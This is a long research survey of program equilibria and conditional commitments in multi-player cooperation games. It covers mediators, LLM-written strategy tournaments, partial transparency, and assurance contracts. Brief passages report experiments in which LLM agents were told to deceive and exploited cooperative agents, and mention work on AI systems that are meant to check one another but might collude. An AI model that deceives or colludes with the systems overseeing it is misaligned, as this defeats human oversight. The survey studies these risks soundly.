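In the comments, benelliott gave a short proof that no programs form a strong equilibrium in such games. When the core is empty, some coalition always receives less than its security value. Its members could submit programs that secure this value and share it so that each gains.

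Slepnev accepted the objection and added a correction to the original post. Another commenter argued that Slepnev had claimed only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, although the proof referred to deviations by any coalition. Benelliott agreed that the program is probably still an ordinary equilibrium, one of infinitely many. In the nomination game, two remaining copies can leave a lone deviator with nothing.

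The program withstands every coalition if the Shapley values lie in the core, as they do in the public goods game, where each player's value is 2. In other games, the core may be non-empty but not contain the Shapley values. Suppose a division of the ten coins takes effect only if pirate 1 and at least one other pirate propose it. Pirate 1's Shapley value is then 6⅔, and the others' are 1⅔ each. Pirates 1 and 2 would get 8⅓ coins between them by running the program, but could get all ten by deviating together. Benelliott suggests modifying the program to use payoffs from the core in such cases. In this example, the core contains only the division that gives pirate 1 all ten coins.

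A reader of the original post asked why the friends should punish their enemies instead of maximising their own profit. Slepnev replied that without the punishment, players could gain by switching programs. He added that a less punitive solution might exist, but he hadn't found one.

The total payoff a coalition can secure is the same whether it chooses its actions before or after the outsiders, as long as both sides can randomise in secret. In one of Slepnev's two-player examples, a player can secure 2 by choosing first and slightly more than 3 by choosing second if neither player can randomise. If both can, the player can secure about 2.5 in either order.

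### Can deviators rely on one another?

Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker standard than strong equilibrium because it ignores deviations that the coalition's own members would abandon. Programs can make some of these deviations self-enforcing. Suppose all three players in the public goods game submit programs that always keep the unit. In the original game, if two players agreed to contribute, each would gain 1/3 by breaking the agreement and keeping their unit. In the program game, they can submit clique programs that contribute only if their two texts match. Each then gets 4/3, and a player who broke the agreement would get 1. The deviation is therefore self-enforcing, so universal defection is no longer coalition-proof.

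The two standards still differ in program games because deviators can't always punish each other. Suppose the three pirates all submit the following program, which isn't in Mennen's post.

- If all three texts match, propose four coins for pirate 1 and three each for pirates 2 and 3.
- If one pirate's text differs, propose five coins for each of the other two.
- If both of the other texts differ, propose nine coins for the lower-numbered of those two pirates and one for yourself.

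A lone deviator gets nothing. If pirates 2 and 3 plan to deviate and take five coins each, pirate 1's program will propose nine coins for pirate 2. Pirate 2 can accept by submitting a program that makes the same proposal, and pirate 3 can't prevent this. Pirate 2 will therefore break any plan that gives him fewer than nine coins. But a plan that gives him nine leaves at most one for pirate 3, who gets three under the original agreement and so wouldn't join.

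The same reasoning rules out the other two pairs, and the three pirates can't all gain at once because they already share all ten coins. The agreement is therefore coalition-proof, although it isn't a strong equilibrium. In the original game, the same division isn't coalition-proof, because pirate 1's proposal can't change in response to a deviation. If pirates 2 and 3 take five coins each, neither gains by switching back.

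Pirate 1's offer works only if pirate 2 is free to accept it. If pirates 2 and 3 could sign an enforceable contract about which programs to submit, their deviation would succeed.

### Mediators who play for those who consent

Players can also delegate their choices to a mediator, a trusted party that plays for everyone who consents. Players who decline choose their own actions. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible group of consenting players. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it can cooperate for both players if both consent, and defect for a player who consents alone.

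This serves much the same purpose as a clique program, but doesn't require matching program texts. The mediator can also toss a coin in secret and use the result for all the players it represents, so it can coordinate punishments that separate programs can't.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarise two results by Monderer and Tennenholtz about mediated equilibria, in which everyone consents and no single player gains by declining. A mediator that only asks players whether they consent can achieve every such equilibrium. In symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff.

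*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, presents the second result as a special case of a theorem about deviations by coalitions. Its mediator achieves the result by choosing at random among the best outcomes. The size of a coalition matters for a simple reason.

1. Let W be the highest total payoff for all n players. The mediator gives everyone W/n on average.
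2. Suppose all coalitions of k players have the same security value v, and k divides n. Split the players into n/k separate coalitions.
3. If each coalition plays the strategy that guarantees it v, their payoffs add up to at least v × n/k. This can't exceed W, so v is at most kW/n.
4. If k players decline, the mediator can hold their total to v by randomising in secret. They get at most W/n each on average, so they can't all gain.

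The argument covers single players in a group of any size and pairs in any even-sized group, but not pairs in a group of three, the coalitions that no mediator could stop in the ten-coin game.

In one example from Davis and colleagues, a mediator can deter coalitions of every size. Suppose ten people each have to run a job on one of two machines. The fast machine is free unless all ten use it, in which case each pays 1. The slow machine always costs 1.1. Each person is better off on the fast machine whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten pay 1.

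The mediator instead picks one person at random to use the slow machine, so each person loses 0.11 on average. If anybody declines, the mediator puts all the remaining jobs on the fast machine. The group that declines must either send one of its members to the slow machine or lose 1 each. Members of a group of two lose at least 0.55 each on average, and members of a group of nine lose about 0.12 each, so no group gains by declining.

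Mediators can fail to achieve the best outcome if players differ. Davis and colleagues show that when two jobs differ in size and costs are proportional to load, the best mediated equilibrium can cost about 21% more than the best possible outcome. With other cost functions, a mediator may be unable to improve on an ordinary equilibrium.

A mediator can do more if it observes the actions of players who decline to use it, as a router in a computer network might. In *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz studied how this information affects which agreements can withstand coalitions. In *Group Dominant Strategies*, they restate one of the results for games in which everyone has the same actions and players who choose the same action get the same payoff. In these games, a fully informed mediator can sustain, as a strong equilibrium, the outcome that maximizes the lowest payoff.

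For definite actions, if some players deviate by declining, the mediator can do this by making everyone else take the same action as one of them. Every action played is then also played by a deviator, so some deviator gets the lowest payoff in the group. That payoff can't be higher than the lowest payoff under the agreement, so this deviator doesn't gain. The public goods game meets the theorem's conditions, but the ten-coin game doesn't, because two pirates who make the same proposal may get different shares.

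An equilibrium in which all players use the mediator need not be coalition-proof, although the unsigned survey *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* states that it always is. The ten-coin game is a counterexample. Suppose the mediator always proposes four coins for pirate 1 and three each for pirates 2 and 3. No single pirate gains by declining, but pirates 2 and 3 can both decline and take five coins each, and neither then gains by going back to the mediator.

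Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train mediators together with the agents they represented. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, some agents chose not to use it, so they added constraints to make using it worthwhile. They considered only deviations by single agents, because the number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

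### Coalitions in repeated games

Coalitions are easier to deter in repeated games if they can commit to acting together for only one round at a time. Ali and Liu (2020) prove a folk theorem for this case in *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games*. If everyone can observe all actions and payments and the players are patient enough, the group can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax value. Allowing for coalitions therefore doesn't shrink the set of possible outcomes.

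The group only needs to punish one member of each coalition, as if that player had deviated alone. Suppose the three pirates divide ten new coins every day, with four for pirate 1 and three each for the others. If pirates 2 and 3 take five each one day, pirates 1 and 3 exclude pirate 2 from then on. Pirate 2 gains two coins once and loses three on every later day. If he values each day's coins at δ times the previous day's, he doesn't gain overall by joining the deviation when 2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/5. The pirates may need to be more patient than this to deter new coalitions from deviating from the punishment itself.

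Secret payments undermine this arrangement. If the members of a coalition can pay one another without being observed, they can share the gains from a deviation so that each benefits, including the one the others would punish. Ali and Liu prove that, however patient the players are, every coalition must then receive at least the lowest total that outsiders can hold it to. In the ten-coin game, each pair would need all ten coins, so no agreement is stable.

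Ali and Liu also consider games in which some players have a veto over how to divide a resource. The group can sustain substantial sharing with players without a veto if payments are observable, but if payments are secret, the veto players always get everything, as pirate 1 does in the core of the game where every division needs his support.

### Making deviations less profitable

If no agreement can withstand every coalition, the players can still look for one that minimizes the largest gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, define such an agreement for ordinary games without programs, where the players may correlate their actions. They show that one always exists.

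In the ten-coin game, some pair can always gain at least 3⅓ coins, or 1⅔ per member. The pirates can limit the gain to this minimum by drawing lots for who gets four coins, with the other two getting three each, and then all proposing that split. Each pirate gets 3⅓ coins on average, so no pair can gain more than 1⅔ per member.

The method also shows how much programs help in the public goods game. Suppose there are no programs and each of the three players contributes with probability p. A player who switches to always keeping the unit gains p/3 on average, while all three gain 1 − p each if they switch to full contribution together. As p rises, the first gain grows and the second shrinks, so the larger of the two is smallest at p = 3/4, where both equal 1/4. With unanimity programs, no coalition can gain by deviating.

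An average gain can be positive even if some members lose, so this measure best suits coalitions whose members can pay one another. Liu and colleagues also consider the smallest gain within a coalition, which is closer to Aumann's requirement that every member gain, but they prove that this version is computationally intractable even in small games.

The version based on averages is also hard to compute for large groups. Even if only single players can deviate, closely approximating the smallest achievable gain is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient when each player's payoff depends on only a few others and these connections form a tree-like network. In a public goods game, every contribution affects everyone, so the network links all players and the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with group size.

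## Experiments with language models and partly readable programs

The equilibria described so far assume that players can write suitable programs and that the programs can read one another completely. Tournaments and experiments with language models test the first assumption, though almost always in two-player games. Other work examines programs, or people, that can read one another only in part.

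### The tournaments of 2013 and 2014

In 2013, Mennen ran a tournament of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between 21 programs written by readers of the website LessWrong. The programs played in pairs, and each received the other's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that runs its opponent against a specific unconditional cooperator and cooperates if the opponent does. This avoids an infinite regress, but an opponent can exploit the sample entry by cooperating with that one program and defecting against all others.

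According to *Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament Results* (2013), the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random, and the winner was biased towards defecting. Luck strongly affected the order. Three equivalent programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, the three cooperators each averaged about 26, the original winner dropped to third place, and a program that in effect always defected came second.

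Few entries punished such programs reliably. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a particular standard command. Simulation also reveals little about opponents that act at random, because a single run doesn't show what they will do next time.

In 2014, tetronian2 organised a tournament that used repeated games instead and let programs run one another without seeing the code. It attracted eleven entries. Neither tournament included games with three or more players.

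### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well language models can read strategic code. They gave 12 models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

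This test is easier than the one PrudentBot applies. Tit for tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate in all ten rounds, so a model can answer correctly without determining whether a program would punish a defector.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could read each other's code. The agents then saw the code and the results and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times. They also used the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

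Agents generally earned most when paired with a cooperative agent. Deceptive agents and agents that only maximised their payoff exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread in a population if agents kept meeting in pairs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising agents displaced the other two types.

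It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first version and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and more like tit for tat. Tit for tat can't work in a one-shot public goods game because there are no earlier moves to react to.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini rewrite two agents' programs in turn, each in response to the other's code. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games, including one in which the best match gives each player a payoff of 11 and the worst mismatch gives each −30. They were less consistent in a grid game where they had to lift each piece of food together. The agents' interests coincided in all these games, so the results don't show whether the method can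 produce cooperation when agents are tempted to defect.

### Strategies written in prose

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with short plain-language documents. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Glass wrote up nine strategies and had each play both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself, which required 81 decisions.

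An amount v is worth ln(1 + v) to a player, so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by about 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. A strategy therefore gains overall from sharing with five more recipients if this leads one more dictator to share with it.

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Recipients that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative recipients, except those that also support defectors | 59.01 |
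| Chivalry | Recipients that would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.65 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.43 |

The other four strategies all share conditionally and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Conditional strategies therefore did best, but the order at the top depends on the stakes. If the dictator had 50 units instead of 60 and the model made the same decisions, Cooperation coalition would beat Mirror. The ranking also depends on which nine strategies took part.

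When two copies of Mirror meet, either both sharing or both keeping everything would be consistent. FairBots resolve the same ambiguity through Löb's theorem. In Glass's tournament, the model resolved it in favor of sharing.

Unlike a clique program, a model can recognise a strategy after its author has reworded it, but it can also misread one. When Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original model on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78.

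Some strategies punish others for how they treat third parties. Cooperation coalition takes everything from Generous, because Generous shares with Selfish. Chivalry punishes Cooperation coalition for this, and Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry in turn. Glass simulated populations in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. With strong selection, Cooperation coalition, Mirror and another conditional strategy came to dominate about 80% of random starting populations, and Generous almost died out. In the other 20%, Generous survived because Chivalry protected it.

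Such disputes could do more damage in a public goods game, where players can't single out one member as a dictator can.

### Experiments with larger groups

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had three or more programs written by language models read one another in a public goods or commons game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose experiments had two players, suggest adding more to see whether two agents would team up against a third.

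*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) puts three language models into a public goods game, but the models choose their actions round by round instead of submitting programs for the others to read.

*CoopEval* (2026) comes closer to binding agreements. Its language-model agents face social dilemmas and can use mediators or contracts. A contract can commit players to share what they gain from another player's costly cooperation. Each agent proposes a mediator or contract, and the agents choose one by approval voting, in which each can approve any number of proposals. A group could use the same procedure to agree on a single program text, a step that Tennenholtz's folk theorem does not explain. But the agents in *CoopEval* vote on one shared mediator or contract instead of submitting programs.

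### Programs that see only part of one another

A program's only information about another may be test results or which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to every program that the opponent might have submitted. The belief depends on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it.

Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if nobody randomises, programs can then sustain only the Nash equilibria of the original game. An opponent's program can respond only to what it observes, so it can't punish a switch to a lookalike that defects. Testing a program has the same weakness if the program can tell a test from the real game.

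The theorem covers two players, but its proof also works for groups. If nobody can distinguish a player's program from a lookalike that always keeps its unit, that player won't contribute in any such equilibrium of the public goods game. But full contribution doesn't require every program to read every other. With a multiplier of 2, it can be an equilibrium if at least one other program can detect each player's defection in a group of three, or at least four others can in a group of nine.

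Duclaux and colleagues then simulated the two-player prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. Each program has a belief about which program it is facing, and cooperates if it puts a probability of at least α on the opponent being one it would cooperate with if it could identify it. A higher α makes programs more cautious. They varied transparency from 0, where the belief reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. They generated the beliefs in two ways, one based on how similarly programs behave and one based on how similar their code is.

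With α at 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection, but at 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. With α at 1, cooperation required full transparency under both kinds of belief.

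These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about proof lengths, which are still an open question. Under the opposite assumption, the simulations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

Programs that act on beliefs can also be exploited. If α is 0.8 and a program assigns a probability of 0.85 to its opponent being FairBot and 0.15 to its being DefectBot, it cooperates even when the opponent is DefectBot. Programs in groups would need still better information about each member. To assign an 80% probability to all eight other members of a group contributing, a program must assign about 97% to each one, if its uncertainties about them are independent.

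Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another but might collude. Cooperation between these systems would be harmful, and limiting what they can learn about one another could help prevent it.

### People who believe others can read them

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply a similar idea to people. A translucent player intends to cooperate but believes that others might notice a change of mind and defect in response. Suppose a player in the public goods game believes that each of the others would notice with probability d, independently of the rest, and would otherwise contribute with probability p. Capraro and Halpern prove that contributing is rational if

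d × p × (m/n) × (n − 1) > 1 − m/n.

The right-hand side is what the player saves by keeping the unit. The term d × p × (n − 1) on the left is the number of contributions the player expects to lose as a result, and each is worth m/n to the player.

A higher return on each contribution always makes contributing easier to justify. The effect of group size depends on what stays constant as the group grows.

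| What stays constant | Players | Return per unit (m/n) | d × p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Multiplier of 2 | 9 | 2/9 | 7/16 |
| Return of 1/2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Return of 1/2 | 40 | 1/2 | 1/39 |

*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) found that people in a public goods game with a constant return of 1/2 contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of 4, but that larger groups cooperated less in an n-player prisoner's dilemma. The public goods result fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Capraro and Halpern set out to explain this pattern, among others. They acknowledge that Charness and Rabin's theory, in which people also care about the group's total payoff and its worst-off member, makes the same predictions for the social dilemmas they consider.

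The model requires only that people believe others might notice. Nobody can notice in anonymous laboratory games, but Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring this expectation from everyday life. They cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 90% of people defected if they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did otherwise. This fits the model, since the other player can no longer react once their choice is known. Capraro and Halpern haven't measured d directly and suggest that future experiments try to.

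### Players who learn by small steps

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that players gradually adjust. In their main example, two players choose numbers θ₁ and θ₂ between −5 and 5. Player 1 cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ₁ + γθ₂)),

and player 2's probability has the same form with the two numbers swapped. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour depends on the other's number. If γ is 0, the players can't respond to each other at all.

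The players start with numbers near 0, so each cooperates about half the time. Each then repeatedly moves their number in the direction that raises their own payoff. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's average payoff by 1.5 at this starting point, while the other player's cooperation raises it by 3.5. If one player raises their number slightly, the other player's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much as the first player's. This increases the first player's payoff if 3.5γ > 1.5, or γ > 3/7. Todorov and colleagues simulated 100 values of γ, with 20 random starting points for each, and the switch from defection to cooperation occurred close to this threshold.

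Their definitions allow any number of players, but they analyse only two. The calculation is easy to extend to the public goods game if each player's probability of contributing depends on their own number plus γ times the sum of the others' numbers. Players who start with equal numbers then move towards contributing if

γ > (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

This is the condition for translucent players, with γ in place of d × p. With a multiplier of 2, the threshold is again 1/4 for three players and 7/16 for nine.

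Players can learn to cooperate without reaching an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a coupling of 0.7 is above the threshold, so players who start near 0 move towards cooperation. But when both players' numbers are at 5, a player who switched to −4.5 would raise their payoff from 3 to almost 4, because they would cooperate only 27% of the time while the other player still cooperated 86% of the time. Players who adjust in small steps don't find this gain, because a slight reduction from 5 doesn't raise their payoff. With a coupling of 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

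Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond to each other, using a small neural network. Players who started with a strong response ended up cooperating, but those who started with no response often did not, even though the network could represent the same cooperative behaviour.

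## Assurance contracts and matching pledges

People already make commitments that depend on other people's commitments without using programs. In an assurance contract, each person pledges money or work to a shared project, and the pledges bind only if enough people make them. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), describes this as the main way to crowdfund public goods. A crowdfunding site collects pledges until a deadline and returns the money if the total falls short of the target.

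A pledge resembles a quorum program, but participants don't have to read each other's code. An organiser counts the signatures or payments and carries out the result, and a court can intervene if somebody backs out.

### Why refunds are not enough

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. People may stay at home because they expect too few others to help, which would make their own work useless, or because they expect enough others to help without them. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers have gathered, nobody's work is wasted, but people can still hope to benefit without helping. If the mayor starts only when everyone agrees to help, a single refusal stops the work, so nobody can free-ride.

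Suppose a good costs 9 and three neighbours each value it at 5. An organiser asks each for 3, on condition that all three pledge. If they do, each ends up 2 better off. Anyone who refused would get 0, so all three pledging is an equilibrium. Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, because one pledge alone changes nothing. In a group of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria, and the group gets the good in only one of them.

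In this example, the neighbours lose nothing if the pledge fails, so they might as well sign. But if pledging takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects someone else to refuse has a reason to stay at home, and others who foresee this will stay at home too.

### A bonus if the campaign fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract. If too few people pledge, the sponsor pays a bonus to those who did. With a bonus of 1, each neighbour faces the following payoffs.

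| Number of other neighbours who pledge | Payoff from pledging | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |

Pledging is now better whatever the others do, so all three pledge, and the sponsor never has to pay the bonus. Cason and colleagues compare this to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising payments that then aren't needed. FairBots also avoid the outcome in which nobody contributes, but by proving things about one another, whereas here the sponsor risks money.

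The sponsor bears all the risk. If one neighbour refuses by mistake or out of spite, the sponsor owes each of the other two a bonus of 1. The bonus can be very small, as long as it is worth more than the trouble of pledging. In return for the risk, the sponsor can charge each neighbour almost 5 and collect nearly 15 for a good that costs 9. Tabarrok expects competition between sponsors to push the price down towards 3. He also assumes that somebody can make the sponsor pay the bonus, as with lottery prizes.

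### When fewer than all must pledge

If two pledges are enough, each pledger must pay 4.5 to cover the cost. A neighbour then gains by pledging if nobody else does (1 instead of 0) or if one other does (0.5 instead of 0). But if both others pledge, refusing gives 5 and pledging gives only 0.5, so pledging is no longer dominant.

Tabarrok shows that if the price is below what the good is worth to each person, exactly the required number of people pledge in every equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The neighbours therefore still get the good, but one of them free-rides, as with quorum programs. If the organiser can stop people who didn't pledge from using the good, as with a bridge, pledging is again dominant for any quorum.

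The neighbours may be unable to agree on who stays out. Suppose each pledges with the same probability p. They are indifferent between pledging and refusing when

(1 − p)² × 1 + (1 − (1 − p)²) × 0.5 = 5p²,

which gives p ≈ 0.37. At least two of them then pledge with probability 31%, compared with 9% if there is no bonus. But exactly one pledges with probability 44%, and the sponsor then has to pay the bonus. Even counting the extra 4.5 that the sponsor collects when all three pledge, the sponsor loses about 0.2 on average.

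Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested a similar situation in an experiment that Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises. Several owners had to agree to sell before a project could go ahead, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. In the second half of the sessions, owners made 35% more sales when they could earn a bonus than when they could not, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

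### When the sponsor doesn't know what people would pay

Sponsors usually have to guess how much people value a good. Tabarrok considers an odd number of people whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The sponsor earns most by requiring pledges from just over half of them, on terms that attract those who value the good at more than 1/2. The campaign then succeeds only half the time, even though the good in this example costs nothing to produce.

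With a quorum of K, the sponsor's expected profit is

1/2 × K × (probability that exactly K people pledge).

Only the case of exactly K pledges matters, because nobody can then withdraw and still get the good. The formula gives a profit of about 2 for 101 people and about 20 for 10,001. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* likewise finds that profit grows with the square root of the number of people, whereas Tabarrok wrote that it would grow in proportion to that number. With 10,001 people, the sponsor can expect to earn only 0.4% of what the good is worth to them.

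The post's author therefore doubts that such contracts can raise much money unless a sponsor can identify many people who value the good above some minimum. The author suggests that artificial general intelligence might do better by predicting what agents want and reading their open-source code.

Commenters on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* raised two practical objections. One was that somebody will always refuse for an obscure reason, so a campaign that needs everyone to pledge would fail. The other was that people who don't care about the good might pledge just to get the bonus. In the three-neighbour example, a person who values the good at 0 gains 1 if the campaign fails and loses 3 if it succeeds, so pledging is profitable on average only if failure is more than 75% likely.

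### Experiments with refund bonuses

*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) proposes bonuses proportional to each person's pledge, so that people compete for them until the pledges reach the target. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first experiment. Participants responded to the bonuses as predicted, though with some systematic deviations.

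In the 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues, students in groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 dollars. They could pledge as often as they liked and saw the total rise, but couldn't withdraw a pledge. Two projects were open at a time. If a campaign failed, some projects paid no bonus, some paid 20% on all pledges, and others paid 20% only on pledges made in the first minute.

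| Bonus | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall when a campaign failed | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | – |
| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% on early pledges only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly, but the difference between the two was not significant. The main advantage of the early bonus was that it cost less. When all pledges earned a bonus, students tended to wait, and many campaigns got close to the target only in the last ten seconds, when it was hard to coordinate.

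Whether a bonus pays for itself depends on the sponsor's profit margin. Cason and colleagues calculated that if a project actually cost 273, the sponsor would earn 15.4 per campaign without a bonus, 3.1 with a bonus on all pledges and 16.4 with an early bonus. The early bonus's gain of 1 over no bonus is well within the margin of error. At a cost of 250, the sponsor would earn 31.8 with an early bonus and 25.4 without a bonus.

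These figures overstate the benefit of the bonus because every project in the experiment was worth funding. The students' values added up to at least 469 each time, for a target of 300. Outside the laboratory, some projects are not worth funding, and sponsors would have to pay the bonus when those projects failed.

This risk can also be useful. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) reports a later experiment in which entrepreneurs who knew the quality of their projects decided whether to offer a bonus. The entrepreneurs offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with a bonus at more than three times the rate of those without.

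Refunds alone seem to have smaller effects. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) varied the fundraising letters that a university sent to 3,000 households. Promising refunds if the campaign missed its target raised contributions by 20%, while increasing the money already secured from 10% to 67% of the target raised them almost sixfold. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) found that automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly in the laboratory, but almost all groups reached the threshold anyway, which left little room for improvement.

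### Letting people set their own conditions

An assurance contract sets the same quorum for everyone, while the binary conditional contribution mechanism that Reischmann and Oechssler analysed lets each person choose their own. A computer then finds the largest group whose conditions are all satisfied and makes its members contribute. Proof-based quorum programs produce the same contributing group, but in the mechanism players submit only a number and leave the reasoning and enforcement to the computer.

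*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports the first experiment with this mechanism. The 195 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, each player had 10 points to keep or contribute, and each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points. In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player either named how many of the other four had to contribute before they would, or refused to contribute at all.

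In the last ten rounds, players contributed 93% of the time with conditions and 60% without. In a harder version, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project, and only that player knew whether they would benefit. Among players who did benefit, the rates were 81% and 53%.

Contributions were similar under the two methods in the early rounds. They then declined in the groups without conditions, as they usually do in such experiments, but not in the groups with conditions. When everyone benefited, at least four players contributed in every group in the last four rounds. In the harder version, contributions fell sharply at the end. Some players tried to free-ride on groups whose members had set demanding conditions, and this made contributions collapse altogether.

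Reischmann and Oechssler's theorem that stable outcomes are efficient assumes that players send only safe messages, which can't leave them worse off than they already are. The experiment supports the conclusion better than the assumption. Of the 20 groups, 14 settled on an outcome, and all 14 outcomes were efficient, but only about half of the messages were both safe and at least as good as the player's previous message.

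*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* extends the mechanism to contributions of any size. Each person sends two offers of the form "I will contribute x if the total is at least y". In an experiment where players knew one another's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto efficient.

In *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, Oechssler (2026) explains why each player needs to be able to make two offers at once. Suppose that in the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, the players' current offers lead each of them to contribute half a unit and get 1.5. A player who replaces their offer with "I will contribute 1 if the others contribute 2" risks losing the agreement if the others don't do the same, which would leave everyone with 1. With two offers, the player can keep the old one as a fallback. Once all three have added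 the new offer, the mechanism can choose full contribution, which gives each of them 2.

Oechssler developed this work partly in discussion with Heitzig, who helped develop the proposal for conditional climate laws. The new version covers any kind of contribution, so a country could combine emission cuts with research spending or a ban on deforestation. Oechssler proves that repeated play leads to Pareto efficient outcomes even if some players don't care what the others contribute. The proof again assumes that players send safe messages, and also that they expect the others to repeat the last agreed offer.

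Oechssler reports that the mechanism has worked in groups of up to 15 people. He also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each donor chose a number and promised to give that many euros if at least that many people promised the same amount or more. For example, if 100 people each promise 100 euros, they raise 10,000 euros. The fundraiser collected more than 60,000 euros.

### Matching pledges

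A matching pledge makes the size of one person's contribution depend on what others give. Joel Guttman studied such pledges in papers from 1978 and 1986, which Oechssler cites as early work on conditional contributions. In the simplest version, players first announce the rate at which they will match the others' direct gifts, then decide how much to give directly.

In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, and without matching, a player who gives 1 unit gets only 2/3 back. If the other two players each match gifts at a rate of 1/4, the pot grows by 1.5 units and the giver gets 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 back, breaking even. Each player can then contribute fully by giving 2/3 of a unit directly and 1/3 in matching.

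At any matching rate above break-even, a direct gift is profitable whatever the others give directly, as long as they have enough left to match it. Matching therefore makes giving a dominant strategy without a sponsor's bonus. In groups of any size, the break-even matching rate equals the threshold for translucent players and for players who learn by small steps, because in all three cases a player contributes only if doing so brings in enough from the others.

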